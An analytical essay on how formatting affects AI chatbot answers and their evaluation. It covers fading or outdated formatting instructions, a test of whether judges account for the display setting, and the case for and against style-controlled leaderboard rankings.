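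The effect of an instruction can also fade during a conversation. In the forum thread *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, a developer who wanted markdown from the API complained of having to repeat the instruction every three to five messages. The default there was plain text, so models can stop following requests for formatting as well as requests to avoid it.

Removing bullets doesn't necessarily produce good prose. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, complained that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. Such paragraphs lack the connections between points, as a condensed list does, but also lack the white space that makes a list easy to scan.

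Breunig partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. That could be right for Fable 5, which had the strict rule. But Opus 5 already had the relaxed rule by July 24, more than a month before Breunig wrote, so its training is a more likely cause. By November 9, Anthropic had kept Opus 5's list rule but added a separate instruction to prefer short, direct sentences to "compressed or clever phrasing", apparently to fix the writing itself.

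Formatting instructions can also become outdated when a model's habits change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, the Korean edition of its guide to that model, earlier models used too many bullets and too much bold in chat, so many developers added rules against them. Fable 5.1 has the opposite tendency. Anthropic now advises developers to delete those rules or replace them with guidance on when formatting is appropriate, because the old rules can remove structure that an answer needs.

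A rough calculation shows how large this overcorrection could be. Suppose that lists suit 40% of an app's answers. An older model used them in 70%, and the developer found an instruction that brought the share down to 40%. In log-odds, that is a drop from 0.85 to −0.41, or about −1.25. If the developer keeps the instruction but switches to a new model that already uses lists in 40% of answers without it, the same log-odds change would lower the share to sigmoid(−0.41 − 1.25), or about 16%, and more than half of the useful lists would disappear.

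Adding a second instruction to balance the first can cancel the first one's effect. When Cho and colleagues told a Llama model only to be concise, the judge found its answers more concise than neutral ones 81% of the time, but more expert only 28% of the time. When they asked it to be both concise and expert, expertise rose to 71% and concision fell to 48%, no better than with no instruction. The same happened with "efficient" and "helpful". In the other three pairs they tried, the first instruction's effect held or grew, so the conflict seems to arise mainly when one quality calls for fewer words and the other for more.

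### A test in which the better answer changes with the setting

A researcher can use the ferry answers to test whether a judge takes the setting into account. The researcher shows the judge the same question and the same two answers each time, the table and the spoken version, and changes only a sentence about where the answer will appear.

| Setting given to the judge | Content of the answers | Better answer |
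|---|---|---|
| Chat window that renders markdown | Both correct | Table |
| Smart speaker | Both correct | Spoken version |
| Screen reader, on a page with properly marked tables | Both correct | Table |
| Chat window, user is on a train | Both correct | Table |
| Smart speaker | Spoken version wrongly allows bikes at 11:40 | Table |

The basic test has a judge compare the same two answers twice, once for a chat window and once for a smart speaker, where the correct verdict is reversed. A judge that ignores the setting gives the same verdict both times, so it is right once and scores 50%, the same as guessing. A better scoring rule gives credit only when both verdicts are right. A judge that ignores the setting then scores 0%, one that guesses scores about 25%, and one that uses the setting correctly scores 100%.

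The other cases catch judges that have learned a shortcut. A judge that associates "read aloud" with plain text will fail the screen-reader case. One that changes its verdict whenever the prompt mentions any circumstance will fail the case where the user is on a train. A judge that gives too much weight to suitability for speech will prefer the fluent answer that sends a cyclist to the wrong ferry over the table, which is correct but would sound clumsy through a speaker.

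For reward models, the scores give more detail than the verdicts:

effect of setting = (table score − spoken score in the chat window) − (table score − spoken score for the speaker)

An effect of zero means the setting made no difference to the comparison, but a large effect doesn't guarantee that the reward model prefers the right answer. If the table leads by 1.2 in the chat window and by 0.5 for the speaker, the effect is 0.7, but the reward model prefers the table in both settings because its general preference for formatting is too strong.

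An AI judge's prompt can state the setting, such as voice or plain text, either on its own line or in a list of grading criteria. Criteria may help, since Maia Polo and colleagues found no gap between people and AI judges on bold text when both graded against detailed criteria. A reward model would probably need training pairs that include the setting. If each pair appears once with a setting where markdown fits and once with a setting where it doesn't, with the labels reversed, formatted answers win exactly half the time. A preference for or against formatting that ignores the setting can't reduce the loss on these pairs, so the model has to learn which settings suit formatting.

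Zhang and colleagues needed only a few hundred matched pairs to train a reward model to score bold text higher. A preference that depends on the setting is more complicated and may take more pairs, which would have to describe each setting in many different ways. Otherwise the model might learn to respond to "smart speaker" but not to "the driver will hear this".

The labels should come from people who receive the answers in the setting they are meant for. Listeners should hear them once, at normal speed, and screen-reader users should use their own software. A labeler who reads both ferry answers on a monitor and tries to imagine them coming from a speaker can still look back at the table, which a listener can't do.

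## Whether adjusting for style removes bias or removes real quality

On July 27, 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first on Compar:IA, the French arena, and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues, who recorded these ranks, point out that the adjusted order looks more plausible to anyone who already expects GPT-5.3 to lead, but that this expectation is not independent evidence. The adjustment corrected a bias against GPT-5.3 if voters were rewarding decoration, but it took away credit Mistral had earned if the model's style made its answers easier to use.

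### The case for adjusting

Leaderboard operators mostly defend style control as a way to measure ability. Scale AI adjusts Showdown so that its rankings reflect "underlying capabilities rather than superficial aspects of presentation". *MedArena* (2026), a study of clinicians' preferences between models, similarly distinguishes "superficial attributes" from "core informational quality". It counts length, headers, lists, bold and the presence of citations as style. A clinician may have good reason to prefer an answer with citations, so researchers can easily classify something useful as style. LMSYS admitted in 2024 that the definition of a confounder, a factor that distorts a comparison, is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

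Another argument is that a ranking that rewards formatting is easy to game, because adding formatting takes little effort. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better there, though neither may reflect much about the underlying model. In data from the site analyzed by Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, the average answer went from about 6 bold passages and 5 bullet points in summer 2024 to 18 and 14.5 in spring and summer 2025. This increase is what one would expect if developers were chasing votes, but it doesn't prove that they were.

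Arena told critics of its testing policies that any non-trivial boost in a model's score "has to come from substantial model improvements". That is true only if formatting doesn't raise the score, or if better formatting counts as a substantial improvement.

Formatting is easy to add, so it reveals little about a model's ability, but it can still be useful to readers, just as prices on a menu are easy to print and useful to diners. Someone who wants to know which company has the most capable model should probably ignore formatting, but someone choosing a chatbot may have reason to care about it.

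Supporters of adjustment can also argue that users can choose a style with a system prompt, so a ranking should measure only what users can't change. Caoui, an economist, thinks that system prompts give only limited control and that developers largely fix a model's response style during training. Developers have had mixed results with formatting instructions, which some models stopped following after a few messages. Most people who use a chat app probably never write a system prompt, so they get the default style.

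### The case against adjusting

Lambert, who helped develop Tülu 3, argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "style is intertwined with what the information is". For example, Meta's Llama 3 models ranked very high on the arena. People generally attribute this to the models being more fun, succinct and clever than others of the time, which Lambert counts as "delivered value". Starling Beta rose ten places after preference training that also made its answers longer, in a way Lambert thinks helped the voters. But Lambert doesn't oppose every adjustment, and credits length corrections in automatic benchmarks with giving useful models that write shorter answers a chance to win.

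Caoui treats formatting as a product feature that consumers value, and uses their votes to estimate how much. Bold text, tables and lists added the most value when people wanted information or practical guidance. Caoui also estimates that the models available in July 2025 were worth 38% to 54% more to the average user than those of a year earlier. Greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain, and features such as tone, readability and formatting accounted for the other 39%.

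These estimates assume that people benefit from whatever they choose. If some voters choose bullets only because they look professional, part of that 39% benefits no one.

A simpler objection to style control is that voters are entitled to their preferences. Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of preference, not of accuracy or technical ability. By that standard, removing people's liking for lists makes the ranking a worse measure, whatever the cause of that liking. Yet Compar:IA turns style control on by default, which is consistent only if the ranking is meant to measure preferences about content and not presentation.

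Zilinskas and colleagues cite evidence that visual cues can also help readers. In a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, cues such as headings and emphasis improved learning on average and made the material feel less demanding. But those studies used teaching materials, not chatbot answers.

### Three explanations for the same votes

Suppose model A uses markdown in 80% of its answers and model B in 30%. When only one answer in a battle has markdown, it wins 60% of the time. When both have it or neither does, each model wins half. In 100 battles, only A's answer has markdown in 56, only B's in 6, and the two match in the other 38. The number that A wins is

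56 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4 + 38 × 0.5 = 55

An ordinary leaderboard puts A ahead by 0.2 in log-odds, or 35 points. A style-controlled leaderboard shows a tie, because A has no advantage when the formatting is the same. The table gives three explanations for these votes. The "fair lead" is the lead A would have if ratings reflected only how well the answers serve readers.

| Why the formatted answer wins 60% | Fair lead for A | Its win rate if the site strips the markdown | Effect of the markdown on readers' understanding or speed |
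|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting saves readers effort | 35 points | 50% | Improves it |
| Formatting only impresses voters | 0 points | 50% | None |
| Careful answers tend to have markdown, and voters respond only to the care | 35 points | 60% | None |

The adjusted tie is right only if formatting merely impresses voters. A regression uses only the votes and the formatting counts, which are identical in all three cases, so it gives the same result for each. More votes would make that result more precise but wouldn't show whether it was fair.

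Real votes probably come from a mixture of these causes. If v is the share of the formatting effect that reflects a real benefit, then

fair lead = adjusted lead + v × (raw lead − adjusted lead)

If v is one half, model A's fair lead is about 17 points. Huang and colleagues published a similar real case, in which NVIDIA's own chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 21 points without style control (1,182 to 1,161) and by 1 point with it (1,095 to 1,094). Even with no sampling error, the fair lead could be anywhere from 1 to 21 points, depending on how much of the effect of length and formatting was a real benefit.

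### Thorough answers that are also more formatted

The third explanation in the table is confounding. Careful answers are better and also tend to contain more markdown, so the regression counts the effect of care as an effect of markdown. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with higher ratings used more bold, lists and headers, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was still 0.46 after they adjusted the ratings for formatting. This is consistent with better models also formatting more, but the adjusted ratings come from the same votes, so the correlation can't show how much of the formatting effect is due to quality.

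*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives a better idea of how far a regression can go wrong when adjusting for length. It tested three kinds of GPT-4 answer to AlpacaEval's questions. The table shows how often each kind beat the benchmark's baseline answers, according to people and to AlpacaEval's regression-adjusted score, which uses GPT-4 as the judge. The last column shows how often people preferred each kind to answers of similar length.

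| GPT-4's answers | People, usual opponent | Adjusted score | People, opponent of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced for quality | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Judged against comparisons between answers of similar length, the regression overcorrected each result. People still clearly preferred the enhanced answers when length was similar, but the adjusted score put them just below even. The choice of judge doesn't explain this, because GPT-4 also preferred the enhanced answers 57.8% of the time against answers of similar length. Matching by length is also imperfect, since a longer opposing answer may also be better.

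Longer answers can also score much higher even after an adjustment for style. In Huang and colleagues' study, one agent retrained its model after seeing users' votes, and the median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. With style controlled, the model's gap to NVIDIA's chatbot still shrank from 207 points to 35. The longer answers were probably more complete, which would be a real improvement, but the regression may also have corrected too little for such an extreme change in length.

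### Formatting as part of what a model does

If formatting saves readers effort, the problem with adjusting for style is that formatting is a mediator, a step between a cause and its result. For example, a model that writes careful answers may put eight installation steps in a numbered list, and the list itself may help the reader follow them.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the model as the treatment in an experiment and the person's judgment as the outcome. The prompt can be a confounder if, for example, harder prompts go to larger models. An arena that draws models at random largely avoids this, so its ordinary ratings are a fair measure of each model's whole effect on votes. Formatting is a mediator in this framework because the model produces it as part of its answer, after the site has drawn the model.

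Style control is meant to measure the part of a model's effect that doesn't pass through formatting. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which LMSYS cited as a precedent, similarly estimates how models would score if their answers were all as long as the baseline's. That's reasonable to estimate, but it isn't the same as measuring which model helps people more. If one doctor's patients recover faster because the doctor explains the treatment clearly, a comparison that holds clarity equal will leave out part of what makes that doctor good.

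Style control removes some of the credit a model earns for formatting well, as critics say, but not all of it. Suppose that a well-placed list adds 0.3 to an answer's log-odds of winning and a pointless list adds nothing. If the two kinds are equally common, the regression will estimate an effect of about 0.15 per list. After that amount is subtracted, a model with well-placed lists keeps half of the credit for each one, and a model with pointless lists is penalized 0.15 for each. Style control removes only the value of an average list, so it still rewards a model for choosing better than average when to use one.

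### From one model's answers to differences between models

The style coefficients come largely from how each model's formatting varies between answers, and that variation isn't random. If most models use lists mainly when the content suits a list, the coefficient for lists will reflect the value of useful lists. When the regression applies that coefficient to a model that puts everything in lists, it deducts more than those lists are worth.

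The French votes suggest that one coefficient can't fit every group of models. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of list items was associated with 13.8% higher odds of winning in battles between low-rated models, but 5.4% lower odds between top-rated models. A single positive coefficient would therefore lower a top model's rating for lists that weren't helping it against other top models. These estimates are rough, and the same votes determined which models counted as top-rated.

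The same problem arises with length. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning when answers were short, but only 6% higher odds when they were already long. Adding a paragraph to a two-line answer probably adds more useful content than adding one to a page-long answer.

The regression also has little data for separating style from quality when a model almost always writes in the same style. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, nobody can accurately estimate how good they would be at the baseline's length. Style control fills this gap with a coefficient learned mostly from other models. o3 often wrote without markdown on Showdown, so the estimate of how it would do with normal formatting must rely heavily on how voters responded to formatting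 in other models' answers. The paper suggests instructing such a model to write shorter or longer answers, which would provide the missing data.

### What the alternatives can settle

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, as Arena does for text. The comparison shows how much a model's position depends on its style. In the French data, the raw and formatting-adjusted ratings put different models ahead in only 5.3% of battles, so for most pairs the dispute doesn't change which model ranks higher.

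Publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings doesn't show which is right, and the default still matters because many visitors will see only that one. The adjusted ranking also depends on which features the operator adjusts for. In the French study, GPT-5.3 rose 18 places when the researchers adjusted for formatting alone, and 43 when they also adjusted for length and language. An operator should therefore choose the features before seeing the results, as Zilinskas and colleagues advise, and say what the adjustment may remove.

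Estimating separate style coefficients for each kind of task would avoid averaging translation and advice together. LMArena has already broken its coefficients down by category, and its Prompt-to-Leaderboard, described in 2025, produces a ranking for a particular prompt. But smaller groups give less certain estimates. The French data had only 2,451 translation battles, and the researchers' keyword rules left about a third of all prompts unclassified. Even a perfect estimate for advice requests wouldn't show whether bold text helped people follow the advice or made it look authoritative.

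A randomized trial like the one LMSYS promised in 2024 would deal with confounding by showing whether the same answers win less often without their markdown. Measuring the change in win rate to within one percentage point would take about 38,400 battles, half with the markdown and half without. That is less than 1% of the 4.2 million votes that Caoui says the site had recorded by October 2025. But if the answers did win less often, the trial couldn't show whether the formatting had been useful or had only impressed voters.

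Bold has a weaker association with winning in longer conversations, perhaps because voters have more evidence about each model by then. To test this, Zilinskas and colleagues suggest checking whether randomly adding or removing formatting changes fewer votes in longer conversations than after a single question. They also propose recording, with voters' permission, how long they spend on the answers and how they scroll, to see whether formatting guides their attention.

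A site could instead show every answer in plain text. This would remove formatting from the vote without a regression, but it would also damage answers that need a table or numbered steps, and the ranking would then describe versions of the models that few people use. A milder approach is to give every model the same instruction to use markdown where appropriate, which Scale AI chose not to do on Showdown. This would prevent a model from losing because of a default setting, while still rewarding one that uses lists when they help. It would also test the system-prompt argument, because if the models' styles remained very different despite the shared instruction, that would mean users can't easily choose a style for themselves. Neither approach shows how much credit formatting deserves, since plain text gives it none and a shared instruction leaves the decision to voters.

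To find out whether formatting helps, researchers have to measure something other than votes, such as which models people use. Willison quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to rank models by their use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between companies' models. These developers have real tasks and a reason to choose well. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first on OpenRouter's monthly list but 20th on the arena, which fits Willison's high opinion of it. However, GPT-4o-mini was third on the same list, probably in part because it was cheap, and Willison warns that one large customer could change the order. People may also keep using a model because its answers look good.

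Arena has moved partly in this direction with Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026 and uses signals such as file downloads, retries and user disapproval. These measures can also be biased. Until September 30, its "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user's correction. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, so Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge.

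Benchmarks with known answers measure ability more directly, and so far the adjusted rankings haven't matched them any better than the unadjusted ones. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French ratings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. The correlation was 0.717 before they adjusted for formatting, 0.703 afterwards, and 0.635 when they also adjusted for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven measures they tried, though each of these changes could be due to chance. The comparison with the Epoch index also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, the two models in the opening example. Still, operators who adjust for style to measure ability should have some evidence that this works, which these results don't provide.

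Benchmark scores can't substitute for a measure of usefulness either. When Huang and colleagues' ten agents retrained their models, changes in benchmark scores had no clear relationship to changes in human ratings.

Asking voters to rate accuracy separately from presentation may not remove the need for a new kind of test. Wu and Aji (2025) found no significant improvement from separate ratings with crowd workers, who had probably missed many of the errors.

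An experiment that randomized formatting and tested comprehension would come closest to answering this question. The site would show the same response with markdown to some people and without it to others, record their votes, and then ask them a question they could answer only from the text. If formatting won votes and also led to faster or more accurate answers, removing all credit for it would be a mistake. If it won votes but made no difference to speed or accuracy, the adjusted ranking would be more accurate, at least for readers who want information. Some people may also enjoy a well-presented response, as Lambert's example of Llama 3 suggests. A comprehension test wouldn't measure that benefit, and operators would have to decide whether their rankings should count it.
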